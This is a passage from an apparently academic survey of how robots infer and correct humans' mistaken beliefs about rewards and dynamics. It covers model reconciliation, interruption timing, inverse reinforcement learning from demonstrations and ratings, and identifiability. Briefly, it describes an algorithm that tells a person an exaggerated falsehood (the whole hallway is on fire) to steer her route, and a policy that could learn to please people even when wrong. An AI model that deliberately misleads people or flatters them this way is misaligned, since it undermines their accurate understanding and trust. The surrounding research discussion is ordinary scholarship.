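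The method assumes the user plans well and knows what actions do, so any bad move comes from a gap in her reward function. The reward function is divided into components, and the hidden state records which ones she knows. In one example, entering the top-left cell of a grid is worth 10 and entering the top-right cell is worth 100. If she heads for the top left when the larger reward is within reach, she probably doesn't know about it.

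The robot computes a policy for every combination of components the user might know. It turns each policy into a hidden Markov model, which gives the probability of a sequence of observations, and finds the model under which the user's moves are most likely. The number of policies doubles with each additional component.

The formula for turning these probabilities into evidence is flawed because the robot weights the $i$-th reward function by $e^{p_i}$ instead of $p_i$, where $p_i$ is the probability of her moves under that function. Suppose her moves have a probability of 0.01 under one reward function and 0.0001 under another. Bayes' rule with equal priors would give the first a probability of 0.99, but the published formula gives it a weight of about 0.502. The probability of a sequence of moves shrinks as it gets longer, so the formula makes less and less use of the evidence.

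The robot then has to decide whether to interrupt. Telling her about a component takes time but may improve everything she does afterwards. In the grid, if an interruption carries a penalty of 5 and there is a probability $p$ that she doesn't know about the larger reward, the robot should tell her about it when $90p > 5$, or when $p$ is above about 0.06.

To choose what to say, the robot simulates how she will act under the reward function it thinks she has. It repeats the simulation with each missing component added in turn and picks the one that improves the result most. It then uses a template to tell her which action will make her fail, where, and which part of the reward is responsible. Since the robot tests one component at a time, it would miss cases like the earlier shortcut, where neither correction helped without the other. It also looks only for reward components she doesn't know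 about, so it would not discover a penalty she has imagined, such as type E's penalty for puddles.

### The sudoku study

Tabrez and colleagues tested a Sawyer industrial robot arm in a game with coloured blocks on a six-by-six board. No colour could appear twice in the same row or on adjacent squares, even diagonally. The person and the robot each filled the three rows nearest to them at their own speed, so early moves could make the middle of the board impossible to complete. The person had to solve a multiplication problem between picking up a block and placing it, which gave the robot time to object.

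The study had 26 participants. When a participant was about to make a fatal move, the robot warned that the game would fail. It also told participants in the justification group which rule they would end up breaking, while the control group got only the warning. Six people apparently made no such move, and the researchers treated them as a third group.

People rated the robot as more helpful when it gave reasons than when it only warned them (p < 0.009). They didn't rate it as significantly more intelligent than in the control group (p = 0.225), and there was no significant effect on how sociable it seemed.

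The clearest result, which the researchers hadn't predicted, was that eight of the ten games in the control group ended in failure, compared with two of ten in the justification group (p ≈ 0.02, two-sided Fisher's exact test). The warnings were equally correct in both groups, but people who got no reason often ignored them. One participant wrote, "I did not believe it as it did not give details". Of the two people who failed despite getting reasons, one had been too absorbed in the game to listen and the other had started to treat the robot as a competitor.

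This is good evidence that a reason makes people more likely to follow a warning, but weaker evidence that the robot can infer which rewards a person is missing. Everyone had learned both rules and solved test puzzles before the game, so they probably knew the rules but hadn't seen that a harmless-looking move would force them to break one later. The robot helped them reason about consequences, which corrections to a person's model don't usually do.

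### Later work on what to say and when to interrupt

A collaborator may need to hear about many states at once. *One-shot Policy Elicitation via Semantic Reward Manipulation* (Tabrez, Leonard and Hayes, 2021) considers someone leaving a burning building who doesn't know where the fires are. The algorithm chooses phrases that together cover all the dangerous places she would otherwise walk through. It minimizes the sum of a penalty for the phrases it uses and a large penalty for covering any part of the route she should take. It may tell her that the centre hallway is on fire when only part of it is, because an accurate description would be harder for her to use. She then believes in some fires that don't exist, but she takes a safe route.

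The algorithm still assumes that only the user's rewards are wrong. If she avoids a corridor because she thinks the door at the end is locked, the robot will try to explain her choice by a danger she has imagined there.

*Autonomous Policy Explanations for Effective Human-Machine Teaming* (Tabrez, 2024) describes a method that gives a justification when its information is most valuable. Experts rated this timing as more useful on average than justifying every recommendation or giving justifications at fixed intervals.

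A larger trial tested the decision to interrupt, though the messages in it were recommendations and not explanations. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Socratic*, built a coach for a person working with a simulated robot when neither can see the whole scene. The coach infers which goal each of them is pursuing, using a model learned from 40 people who had played the same tasks and reported their intentions. If $g^*$ is the expected score with well-matched goals and $\hat{g}$ the expected score with the inferred ones, it interrupts when

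$$g^* - \hat{g} > c + \delta$$

where $c$ is the cost of an interruption and $\delta$ is a safety margin. In a task about carrying boxes, the 30 people with a coach scored 90.8 on average after subtracting the cost of interruptions, and the 30 without one scored 78.6 (p < 0.001). In a flood rescue, they saved 6.1 people out of 7 compared with 5.3 (p < 0.01). The coach interrupted about four times in the first task and twice in the second.

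So a simple comparison of benefits and drawbacks can produce a small number of useful interruptions. But some of the improvement may come from extra information rather than good timing, because the coach could see the whole scene, the players couldn't, and the control group got no advice.

### Policies that adapt to feedback

Soni and colleagues' system updates its belief about a person, but its labelling models don't change after training. A robot could go further and learn from how people respond to the explanations it gives. Several systems from 2025 and 2026 move in this direction, mostly by adapting the form of an explanation.

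*SNAPE-PM* (Robrecht, Kowalski and Kopp, 2025) presents a system that explains a board game. The system estimates the listener's expertise, mental load, attentiveness and cooperativeness from her feedback. After each response, it plans again whether to introduce a new fact, repeat one, or give an example or comparison. Unlike a fixed user type, these estimates can change as the listener's attention drifts. The researchers tested the system in 140 conversations with each of five simulated listeners. An explanation took about 135 turns for a quick and attentive listener and about 482 for one who struggled.

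This shows that the system adapts, but not that adapting helps. The simulated listeners gave positive or negative feedback at random with fixed probabilities, so a better explanation couldn't improve their understanding.

*Mind the Prompt* (Vázquez, Evangelidis and colleagues, 2026) uses a POMDP whose hidden state is the user's attention and understanding. Its policy chooses the level of detail, tone and format, and a language model then writes an explanation of a plan that fits those choices. The system learns by counting how often people with similar jobs accept or reject each option. In a constructed scenario, AI experts had accepted explanations in paragraphs 29 times and rejected them 8 times. With one added to each count, the estimated acceptance rate was $30/39$, or 77%. After more feedback, the counts were 34 acceptances and 57 rejections, the estimate fell to $35/93$, or 38%, and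 the system switched to step-by-step lists.

They also surveyed 32 people, who rated the detail, tone and format of two successive explanations. For a construction plan, 40 of the 96 ratings went up, 30 went down and 26 stayed the same. Among the four experts in finance and management, seven of the twelve ratings went down. These ratings are weak evidence about the learning method, because the second explanation followed preferences that participants had just stated, not a policy learned from feedback. The questions also changed, from how appropriate each feature was to whether it was better than before.

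The most informative experiment, reported in *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (Silva, Schrum and colleagues, 2025), measured what people did as well as what they liked. Participants directed a simulated self-driving car through a city with roadblocks. At each junction, an assistant suggested a turn and explained it with a sentence, a highlighted image or a decision tree. About 30% of the suggestions were wrong, and participants had learned how to spot the faulty explanations that came with them. They also said each time whether they would like more explanations of that kind.

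From these answers and from people's mistakes, the assistant built two probability distributions over the three kinds of explanation. One, $d_P$, favoured the kinds a person liked, and the other, $d_T$, favoured the kinds with which she made fewer mistakes. It then drew the next explanation from a mixture:

$$d_B = w \, d_P + (1 - w) \, d_T$$

A neural network predicted which way she would turn. The weight $w$ was high when the network was confident that she would choose correctly, so her preferences counted most when there was little risk.

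Sixty people each tried this balanced strategy and one of four alternatives. They accepted significantly fewer wrong suggestions with the balanced strategy than with random explanations (p = 0.03) or with a strategy that followed only their preferences (p = 0.02), but the preference-only strategy got more positive answers during the drive (p = 0.02). The balanced strategy didn't differ significantly from always using sentences, which had done best in an earlier study with 30 people. Each comparison probably had about 15 participants, so the study could easily have missed a real difference.

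The conflict between liking an explanation and using it well also matters for a robot that chooses which facts to tell people. A policy trained only to collect "explicable" labels could learn to satisfy people even when the robot is wrong. Silva and colleagues could detect this because they knew the correct turn at every junction, but they note that a robot outside a simulation may not have that information.

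## Inferring the human's transition probabilities and rewards

To use the exact method, the robot needs the employee's transition probabilities and rewards, which a classifier of her reactions doesn't provide. Several methods estimate these numbers from a person's actions or from her judgements of the robot's actions. They all assume that she plans fairly well with whatever model she has, so that her choices and judgements carry information about it. The estimation is easiest when the robot already knows the rewards she has in mind.

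### Known rewards and unknown dynamics

*Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) suggests that people who operate a machine badly may be acting sensibly on wrong beliefs about what its controls do. If researchers set the goal themselves, they only need to infer those beliefs.

The usual way to learn dynamics is to record what happens after each action, but this gives the real dynamics rather than the ones the person expects. Suppose the employee steers the warehouse robot by remote control and presses "left". The robot's next position shows what the button does, but the only evidence of what she expected is her decision to press it.

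Reddy and colleagues connect expectations to decisions with a standard model of someone who usually picks the better action but sometimes makes mistakes:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp Q(s,a)}{\sum_{a'} \exp Q(s,a')}$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the value she assigns to taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then carrying on in the same way. In the first warehouse example, the employee valued the direct route at about 6.0 and the detour at 3.6. If she chose between them by this rule, she would take the direct route with probability $1/(1 + e^{-2.4})$, or about 0.92. Her values follow from her beliefs through the soft Bellman equation:

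$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s') \left[ R(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s') \right], \qquad V(s) = \log \sum_{a} \exp Q(s,a)$$

In the ordinary Bellman equation, $V(s)$ is the value of the best action. The soft version replaces that maximum with a smooth approximation, which allows for her mistakes. $T$ stands for the dynamics she believes in, which may be wrong.

Reddy and colleagues' algorithm, inverse soft Q-learning, works backwards from her choices to $T$. It adjusts one set of dynamics, shared by all tasks, and a separate $Q_i$ for each task $i$ to minimize

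$$\sum_{i} \sum_{(s,a) \in D_i} -\log \pi_i(a \mid s) \; + \; \frac{\rho}{2} \sum_{i} \sum_{s,a} \delta_i(s,a)^2$$

where $D_i$ contains her choices on task $i$ and $\delta_i$ is the difference between the two sides of the soft Bellman equation. The first term is small when the values make her choices likely. The second is small when those values follow from the known rewards and the estimated dynamics, and $\rho$ sets its weight. Without the second term, the algorithm could fit her choices with arbitrary values and learn nothing about $T$.

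Observing one task is not enough to infer how the employee thinks the buttons work. If she only steers to the chute, the algorithm can explain every press by assuming she expected that button to take the robot straight there. If she steers to many different places, she will press the same button in the same cell on the way to several of them, and she can't expect it to lead straight to them all. Reddy and colleagues also tried limiting the estimated dynamics to next states that some real action could produce. This assumes that she may confuse the buttons but doesn't expect the robot to jump across the room.

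The algorithm could in principle also work with unknown rewards, but Reddy and colleagues found that this usually made the correct dynamics too hard to learn.

The first test of the inference method used simulated users in a seven-by-seven grid, where any of the 49 cells could be the target, with 1,000 demonstrations per task. Some users mixed up the four direction buttons in the same way everywhere, while others mixed them up differently in different cells. The estimates improved with more tasks and were much better for the consistent mix-up. Limiting the possible next states helped with the consistent mix-up but had varying effects on the other kind.

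In another simulation, a user pushed an object around as if it had no inertia. The algorithm estimated eight numbers describing the motion and correctly found that the user expected the buttons to control velocity, when they actually controlled acceleration.

### Twelve people landing a spacecraft

Reddy and colleagues then asked 12 people to play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Nine possible landing sites gave nine tasks with known rewards, and each person attempted each task five times without assistance. The algorithm compared 100 random versions of the game's physics to find the ones in which people's choices made the most sense. The players' behaviour fitted a slower game than the real one.

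To assist the players, the system used this result to work out what they expected each button press to do, then took the action whose real effect was closest to that. With this help, people landed successfully more often and crashed less often (p < 0.0001 for both). On a seven-point scale, their agreement that their intended actions were carried out rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

This is good evidence that the estimated dynamics are useful for assistance, but weaker evidence that they describe what people believed. Someone who knows exactly how fast the game runs but reacts slowly might also play as if it were slower. Reddy and colleagues point out that people may know the real dynamics and plan with simpler ones because the real ones are too hard to work with. Assistance can help in all of these cases, but an explanation can help only if the belief is false, so telling a player with slow reactions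 that the game is fast won't improve her play.

The study also doesn't show that the method can tell one person's beliefs from another's. To assist each player, the researchers used a model trained on the previous players, and they report that a model trained on the player's own attempts was the same. The players may have shared one mistaken belief, or the 100 versions may have been too few to reveal differences between the players' beliefs.

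### Both unknown, from demonstrations

Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*, had earlier tried to infer rewards and dynamics together. Their formulation has three sets of parameters: the demonstrator's rewards $\theta_R$, the dynamics she believes in $\theta_{A}$, and the real dynamics $\theta_{T}$. Leaving out the starting states, the log-probability of her demonstrations is

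$$\sum_{t} \left[ \log \pi_{\theta_R,\,\theta_A}(a_t \mid s_t) + \log P_{\theta_T}(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t) \right]$$

The first term covers what she chose to do, and the second covers what happened afterwards. This structure is right for a person with false beliefs, but Herman and colleagues assumed in their experiments that the demonstrator knew the real dynamics, so $\theta_A$ and $\theta_T$ were the same.

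That assumption makes the problem much easier because the outcomes of her actions then give information about her beliefs. It also lets the algorithm draw conclusions about places she never goes. If an expert always walks around a forest that lies on the shortest route, the forest is probably hard to cross.

Herman and colleagues simulated this kind of choice on grids made from satellite images. Moves succeeded with probability 0.8 on open ground and 0.3 in the forest. With limited data, their method estimated the dynamics more accurately than counting outcomes did, and it made better predictions than two methods that didn't refine the dynamics. Its predictions also transferred better to a second map. The demonstrations came from a simulated expert who followed the choice rule the method assumed, so the experiment provides little evidence about how well the method would work with people.

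An explainer needs to drop the assumption that $\theta_A$ equals $\theta_T$. Without it, outcomes give no information about the person's beliefs, which have to be inferred from her choices, and those depend on both her rewards and her beliefs. According to *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), an algorithm that fits both without further constraints makes an expert's actions look good by raising the reward and also by changing the believed dynamics so that those actions lead to better states. The algorithm then can't distinguish a truly high reward from "falsely optimistic dynamics".

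Reddy and colleagues compared the two approaches. They adapted Herman and colleagues' method so that the user's beliefs about the dynamics could differ from reality, and used it to infer those beliefs and the rewards together. This did better than chance, but much worse than first learning the beliefs on tasks with known rewards, then using them to infer the rewards on a new task. For a robot that people steer, this suggests starting with a few assigned destinations, so that the rewards are known.

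A person who can't see the whole situation is harder to model, because her choices also depend on what she thinks the current state is. *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (Kwon, Schrater and colleagues, 2020) presents a method for this case, developed to study animals. In the task, an animal moves through virtual reality towards a spot where a "firefly" flashed briefly. It sees the ground moving past but no landmarks, so it has to keep track of its own position.

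They first trained one neural network to act well under any combination of dynamics, sensory noise and rewards in a family of models, then searched for the combination that made the observed behaviour most likely. They closely recovered a simulated agent's parameters from 500 of its trips. But that agent followed a model in the family they searched, and a real animal or person may not.

### Ratings of the robot's behaviour

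The warehouse employee doesn't steer the robot, but she could rate its trips. *What Is It You Really Want of Me?* (Gong and Zhang, 2020) infers both the rater's rewards and her beliefs about the robot's dynamics from such ratings. In its example, a robot vacuum cleaner skips the living room because it gets stuck on hardwood floors. An owner who doesn't know this gives it a low rating. If the robot assumes she understands its limits, it will draw the wrong conclusion about what she wants.

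In their model, the person works out how she would expect the robot to behave, given her rewards and beliefs, and compares its trip with that. For a trip of $n$ steps, her expected rating is

$$\tilde{\gamma}_H = \gamma_{\max} \left( \prod_{i=1}^{n} \tilde{\pi}(a_i \mid s_i) \right)^{1/n}$$

where $\gamma_{\max}$ is the highest possible rating and $\tilde{\pi}$ is the policy she expects, which again allows for some mistakes. Her actual rating varies around this value with a Gaussian distribution.

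The expression in brackets, with its exponent, is a geometric mean, so long trips don't get low ratings merely because they have more steps. A single strange action still lowers the rating a lot. If she gives three actions a probability of 0.9 and a fourth a probability of 0.1, the geometric mean is about 0.52, so the trip gets 5.2 out of 10, whereas an ordinary average would give it 7.

If two actions are equally good, the formula can't give either a probability above 0.5, so a faultless trip across an open floor may get only half the maximum rating. The formula also covers only actions, not their outcomes, so a slip that she thought impossible wouldn't lower the rating unless the robot's next actions looked wrong to her.

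Gong and Zhang model a state's reward as a weighted sum of its features, $R(s) = w \cdot \Phi(s)$. They represent uncertainty about the weights $w$ with a Gaussian distribution with mean $\mu$. For each state and action, they represent uncertainty about the believed probabilities of the next states with a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over lists of probabilities that add up to 1. For example, a Dirichlet with parameters (8, 1, 1) gives three outcomes average probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Parameters of (80, 10, 10) give the same averages with more certainty.

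Calculating the exact posterior, meaning the probability of every combination of weights and beliefs given the ratings, is too hard. Gong and Zhang use variational inference, which picks a simpler distribution $q$ and adjusts it to be as close to the posterior as possible. They do this by maximizing

$$\mathcal{L}(q) = \mathbb{E}_q \left[ \log p(\Gamma, Z, w, \Theta) - \log q(w, \Theta) \right]$$

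where $\Gamma$ is the set of ratings, $Z$ the rated trips and $\Theta$ the believed transition probabilities. At each step, the algorithm draws $K$ samples of $w$ and $\Theta$, computes the policy a person with each sample would expect, and predicts her ratings. It then moves the mean of the weights:

$$\mu \leftarrow \mu + \frac{\eta}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \nabla_\mu \log q(w_k) \left[ \log p(\Gamma \mid Z, w_k, \Theta_k) + \log p(w_k) - \log q(w_k) \right]$$

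Here $\eta$ is the step size. Samples that predict the ratings well have more influence, so $\mu$ moves towards their weights. The last two terms keep the estimate from moving too far from the prior, which is what the algorithm assumes before it has any ratings. A similar update changes the Dirichlet parameters. Both updates are noisy, so Gong and Zhang subtract a correction that reduces their variance without changing their average.

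### Results with simulated and real raters

The simulated test used another seven-by-seven grid, with a good location in one corner and a bad one in another. The simulated raters were wrong about the controls. Some thought "up" and "down" were reversed, and others thought all four directions were rotated.

A mistake like this can reverse the apparent preference. Suppose a rater wants the robot to go to the top of the grid but thinks that "down" moves it up. She gives high ratings when it chooses "down", although this takes it to the bottom. A method that assumes she understands the controls will infer that she wants the robot to go to the bottom.

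The table shows the errors in the estimated rewards and beliefs, where lower is better:

| Method | Reward error, reversed | Belief error, reversed | Reward error, rotated | Belief error, rotated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gong and Zhang's method | 12.17 | 0.06 | 12.61 | 0.08 |
| Herman and colleagues' method, adapted to ratings | 16.43 | 0.38 | 17.62 | 0.57 |
| Gong and Zhang's method, assuming correct beliefs | 26.72 | 0.56 | 23.96 | 0.91 |
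| Standard inverse reinforcement learning | 23.32 | 0.56 | 28.02 | 0.91 |

The two methods that assumed correct beliefs learned roughly the opposite of the true preferences. Allowing for false beliefs fixed this. In the reversed case, Gong and Zhang's method cut the belief error by almost 90% compared with the version that assumed correct beliefs, but the reward error by only 54%. It got the pattern of rewards right but was less accurate about their sizes.

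In a user study, people rated a robot that fetches coffee. When it rains, the robot can carry an umbrella to stay dry, but it may then spill the coffee. One group saw a humanoid robot and the other a wheeled one. After the researchers removed invalid responses, each group had 12 people.

Before rating anything, people who saw the humanoid thought a spill was more likely than people who saw the wheeled robot did (3.58 compared with 2.92 on a five-point scale, p = 0.047), although the humanoid was actually less likely to spill the coffee in the simulated task. People also cared more about the humanoid getting wet (3.67 compared with 2.83, p = 0.027). The method recovered the direction of both differences from the ratings. The version that assumed people's beliefs were correct got the difference in concern about rain backwards.

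These results are encouraging but don't show that the method can measure one person's beliefs. The method had to get the direction of two differences between groups right, which guessing would do one time in four. Each person rated only seven trips, and the task's six yes-or-no features allow up to 64 states. Seven ratings can't determine separate transition probabilities for every state and action, so most of the detail in each person's estimated model must have come from the prior. Gong and Zhang acknowledge that the solution isn't unique and that adding unknown dynamics makes this worse.

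### A posterior that can't show a trade-off

To keep the calculation manageable, Gong and Zhang split their approximate posterior into two independent parts:

$$q(w, \Theta) = q(w) \, q(\Theta)$$

The ratings often link the person's beliefs to her rewards, but in this distribution, learning more about her beliefs would never change the estimate of her rewards. In the earlier shortcut example, the robot saves 4 units by risking a slip, and the true slip probability and penalty are 0.1 and 20. Suppose an employee's ratings show only that her expected loss from slipping is about 10 units. She might think the probability is 0.5 and the penalty 20, or the probability is 0.1 and the penalty 100.

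A suitable posterior would give each of these pairs a probability of one half. If the posterior has to treat the two numbers as independent, giving each value a probability of one half gives all four combinations a probability of one quarter. But the ratings rule out two of them, 0.5 with 100, which has an expected loss of 50, and 0.1 with 20, which has an expected loss of 2. Variational inference strongly penalizes giving probability to pairs that the ratings rule out, so it will tend to put nearly all the probability on one of the two possible pairs.

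This trade-off can lead the robot to choose an unhelpful message. If the robot settles on 0.5 and 20, it will tell her that the slip probability is only 0.1. If she actually believes 0.1 and 100, she already knows this and will still reject the shortcut. A robot that accounted for the trade-off would give both facts or find out more first.

Gong and Zhang also fix the spread of the Gaussian in advance. More ratings can change the estimated rewards but can't make the robot more certain of them, so the spread doesn't indicate how reliable the estimate is.

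### From ratings to comparisons

Gong (2022), in *What Do You Want Me To Do?*, extended joint estimation to continuous movement and replaced ratings with comparisons. A person sees two short segments of behaviour and picks the one she prefers. The probability of her choosing a segment $\tau$ is proportional to

$$\prod_t \hat{f}(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t) \; \exp \left( \sum_t \hat{r}(s_t, a_t) \right)$$

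apart from a term for the starting state. Here $\hat{f}$ is the dynamics she believes in and $\hat{r}$ is her reward function. Most methods that learn from preferences use only the second factor. The first makes her favour segments whose outcomes she finds likely. If two segments earn the same reward but she gives their outcomes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, she should choose the first 90% of the time.

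In one simulated task, a robot could take an icy corridor, which it handled well, or a sandy one, where it might get stuck. The simulated person believed that ice was the problem. After 800 comparisons, Gong's method performed as well as an agent that had the true rewards, while a leading method that assumed the person's beliefs were correct learned to avoid the ice. In a version of Lunar Lander with a wind that the person didn't know about, neither method matched the agent with the true rewards.

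Much of the method's success seems to depend on the prior. Gong assumed that the person's beliefs were a distorted version of the real dynamics, and started the search there. This gave better estimates of both beliefs and rewards than a random start. The assumption is sensible for someone with a few misconceptions, but less so for someone who has misunderstood the whole task. The method also treats rewards and beliefs as independent in its posterior, so it can't show trade-offs between them.

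### Replacing both unknowns with a surrogate reward

A robot that only wants to behave as people expect may not need to separate rewards from beliefs. Gong and Zhang, in *Explicable Policy Search* (2022), replace both with a single surrogate reward, which measures how expected a step is:

$$u_H = \log T_H(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t) + \log \pi_H(a_t \mid s_t)$$

$T_H$ is the dynamics the person believes in and $\pi_H$ is the policy she expects. To learn the sum, they show people pairs of segments and ask which is more expected, not which is better. The robot then maximizes

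$$\mathbb{E} \left[ \sum_t \gamma^t \left( r_A + \lambda \left( u_H + H_T + H_\pi \right) \right) \right]$$

where $r_A$ is the reward its designers gave it and $\lambda$ is the weight on being explicable. $H_T$ and $H_\pi$ measure how random the next state and the robot's own choices are. They appear because Gong and Zhang want the whole distribution of the robot's behaviour to match the one she expects, so it shouldn't simply repeat the single most expected trip. A strange side effect is that the robot gets some credit for going to places where outcomes are unpredictable.

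They prove that only one surrogate reward reproduces the person's expected distribution of trips, but the robot can't recover the two probabilities that make up that reward. If she gives an action a probability of 0.8 and its outcome a probability of 0.5, the surrogate is $\log 0.4$, or about −0.92. Swapping the two probabilities gives the same number. The robot would know that the step is somewhat unexpected, but not whether its choice or the outcome surprised her.

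In two simulated tasks, the person expected a robot to take a sandy route because she thought it would slip on ice. When the robot was likely to get stuck in sand, it took the icy route anyway. When the sandy route was only slightly worse, the robot took it, as she expected, and its average return was 92.4 instead of a possible 93.3. Gong and Zhang set $\lambda$ by hand to get a reasonable compromise.

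Gong and Zhang also tested the idea on a simulated car that has to react when the vehicle in front suddenly slows down on a sleety day. Of 14 people, 12 expected the brakes to work well despite the sleet. The car that took their expectations into account braked first and then changed lanes. Eleven other people gave it an average rating of 7.6 out of 10, compared with 5.0 for a car that changed lanes immediately and 5.9 for one that learned only from people's expectations and stayed in its lane. The three averages differed significantly (p = 0.037), but Gong and Zhang don't report which pairs differed significantly.

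The car adapted to the passenger's false belief without correcting it. A passenger who drives herself home in the same weather might have been better off learning that brakes work poorly on sleet. Work from 2025 has the agent match human expectations only within limits on safety and performance, but it also leaves the human's false beliefs uncorrected.

### What an explainer could do with the estimates

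A robot that has estimated the transition probabilities the human believes can look for those that differ from its own and turn the differences into messages. It can also keep using the estimate if the warehouse layout changes, whereas the 2019 labelling model would need new labels.

If the robot estimated both rewards and dynamics, it would have everything the exact search needs except the starting states and the discount factor. It could work out which route the employee expected, how bad its own route looks to her and which combination of corrections would change her mind. But it would have to decide how to interpret the estimated rewards. Gong and Zhang treat them as what the person wants, so the robot should adopt them. In model reconciliation, they are the person's beliefs about the robot's rewards, which the robot may correct. If the employee's ratings imply a heavy penalty for late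 deliveries, she may have misunderstood the robot's instructions, or she may have a good reason to want the packages sooner.

The surrogate reward gives an explainer less information. It scores how unexpected a step is, and it can cover steps outside the robot's usual policy because people compare varied behaviour during training. The robot could use this score to decide when to explain something, but it would still need the labelling model or an estimate of the human's underlying beliefs to decide what to say.

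These methods estimate what the person believes before the robot explains anything. Unlike the labelling model, they don't take explanatory messages as input, so the robot has to assume how a message will change those beliefs.

The methods also take the discount factor as given, so the robot can mistake a difference in discount factors for a difference in rewards. In the earlier example, an uninspected delivery earns 5 and an inspected one 10, and an overseer with a discount factor of 0.9 prefers the direct route. If the robot assumes that she uses 0.95, it can only explain her preference by concluding that she values an uninspected delivery at more than about 6. It would then tell her that the delivery earns 5, which she already knew.

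Even an accurate estimate may describe her beliefs in terms she doesn't use, which was one of Sreedharan and colleagues' reasons for learning labels instead. In the Lunar Lander study, for example, Reddy and colleagues say the players seemed to underestimate gravity, but the setting that best accounted for their behaviour was the speed of the game. The two are closely related in the game's physics, because a slower game also has weaker forces. But a player who thinks in terms of gravity may not recognise "the game runs faster than you think" as a correction of anything she believed.

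The same problem affects the length of an explanation. Someone who thinks that "up" and "down" are reversed has one false belief, but it appears as 98 wrong entries in Gong and Zhang's grid, which has separate probabilities for each of four actions in each of 49 cells. A robot that corrected the entries one by one would make a simple point hard to see. Sreedharan and colleagues' general scheme avoids this by expressing both models in a form people can interpret before comparing them. The right concepts therefore have to be chosen before fitting the model, because the fit doesn't show which ones the person uses.

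## What labels, ratings and behaviour can and cannot reveal

Two employees, Asha and Ben, watch the robot take the shortcut from the earlier example, which saves 4 units but risks a slip. Asha thinks the robot slips half the time and the penalty for a slip is 20. Ben thinks it slips one time in ten and the penalty is 100. Both expect a loss of 10 from slipping, so both think the robot should have taken the long way.

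The robot can't tell the two people apart if it only collects their opinions of the shortcut. They mark the same step as inexplicable and give the trip the same low rating, and both would avoid the shortcut if they had the controls. Changing how much the shortcut saves doesn't help, because both would accept it once it saved more than 10 units. A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind determine it uniquely. Here the product $pL$ is identifiable, but the slip probability $p$ and the penalty $L$ are not.

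This matters when the robot has to choose a message. The true slip probability is 0.1 and the true penalty is 20, so a message about the slip probability satisfies Asha but not Ben, who needs to hear about the penalty.

### A message as an experiment

The robot can use this difference to find out which belief the person holds. It tells them the slip probability and asks again what they think of the shortcut. If they now accept the shortcut, the robot stops; otherwise, it tells them the penalty too. When people like Asha and people like Ben are equally common, this takes 1.5 messages on average, compared with 2 for telling everyone both facts.

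The experiment can fail if the person doesn't fully believe the message. Suppose Asha lowers her estimate only halfway, from 0.5 to 0.3. Her expected loss is then 6, so she still rejects the shortcut, and the robot wrongly concludes that she is like Ben. It then tells her that the penalty is 20, which she already knew. The robot can allow for this by treating her answer as evidence rather than proof. If one in five people like Asha reject the message, a person who still objects is like Ben with probability $0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1)$, or about 0.83.

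It also fails if the person infers more than the message tells them. Ben might reason that a robot that calmly mentions its slips can't be risking a disaster. If he lowers his estimate of the penalty below 40, he accepts the shortcut, and the robot concludes that he is like Asha. This does less harm at first, because Ben is satisfied. But the robot is now wrong about what he used to believe, and may choose a poor explanation of the same shortcut for one of his colleagues.

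The robot can also run useful experiments that don't involve messages. Suppose another shortcut also saves 4 units and crosses the same kind of floor, but both employees know that a slip there has a penalty of only 10. Asha expects to lose 5 from slipping and rejects the shortcut, while Ben expects to lose 1 and accepts it. The robot could also ask about outcomes instead of decisions. If it crosses ten times and slips once, Asha should be surprised, because she gives one slip or fewer a probability of about 1%, while Ben gives it about 74%.

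### Rewards that fit the same behaviour

Even if the robot knew exactly what people believed about slips, their behaviour would not fully determine their rewards. Ng and Russell noted this problem when they introduced inverse reinforcement learning in 2000. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes three causes. If every action earns the same reward, any behaviour is optimal. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number does not change which behaviour is optimal. One policy can also be optimal under two meaningfully different reward functions.

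Ng, Harada and Russell had described an important family of such functions in 1999. Take any function $\Phi$ that gives each state a number, and change the rewards to

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

This is called potential shaping, and it leaves the optimal policies unchanged. For example, let $\gamma$ be 0.95, and let $\Phi$ be 2 at the docking station and 0 everywhere else. The robot then gets an extra 1.9 for entering the station, loses 0.1 for each move it waits there, and loses 2 for leaving. If it enters and leaves on the next move, the discounted total is $1.9 - 0.95 \times 2 = 0$. An employee who believes these bonuses and penalties exist therefore expects the same policy as one who doesn't.

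The ambiguity does not harm predictions of what the employee expects, but it may harm explanations, because the robot corrects one parameter at a time. If the robot truthfully tells this employee that leaving the station carries no penalty, she will think it can collect a reward of 1.9 every time it enters. Going in and out forever would then be worth $1.9 / (1 - 0.95^2)$, or about 19.5, which is more than a delivery worth 10. The robot's policy, which looked right to her before the message, would now look wrong.

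Few people will hold a belief like this, but an algorithm can still infer it, since it fits their behaviour as well as a simpler belief does. The robot would then correct mistakes that nobody had made. A designer can prevent this by allowing only rewards that people plausibly have in mind, such as rewards for deliveries and penalties for slips.

### What a second environment adds

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly which rewards fit an observed policy. They assume that the person follows the noisy choice rule that Reddy and colleagues used, and that the observer knows the transition probabilities, the discount factor and how noisy the choices are. For any function $v$ of the states, the reward

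$$r(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s') \, v(s')$$

produces the observed policy $\pi$, where $\lambda$ measures the noise. The policy gives no information about $v$, which turns out to be the value the person assigns to each state.

The warehouse has up to 324 states with four actions each, so there are 1,296 rewards to find. The four action probabilities in a state add up to 1, so the policy gives only $324 \times 3 = 972$ independent numbers, 324 fewer than are needed to determine the rewards.

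The gap exists because a choice mixes the immediate reward with the value of whatever comes next. A second environment can separate them if it changes what comes next but keeps the rewards the same. Cao and colleagues prove that two environments are enough to recover the rewards up to a constant if they differ in the right way. Write $T$ and $\gamma$ for the first environment and $\tilde{T}$ and $\tilde{\gamma}$ for the second, and consider the equation

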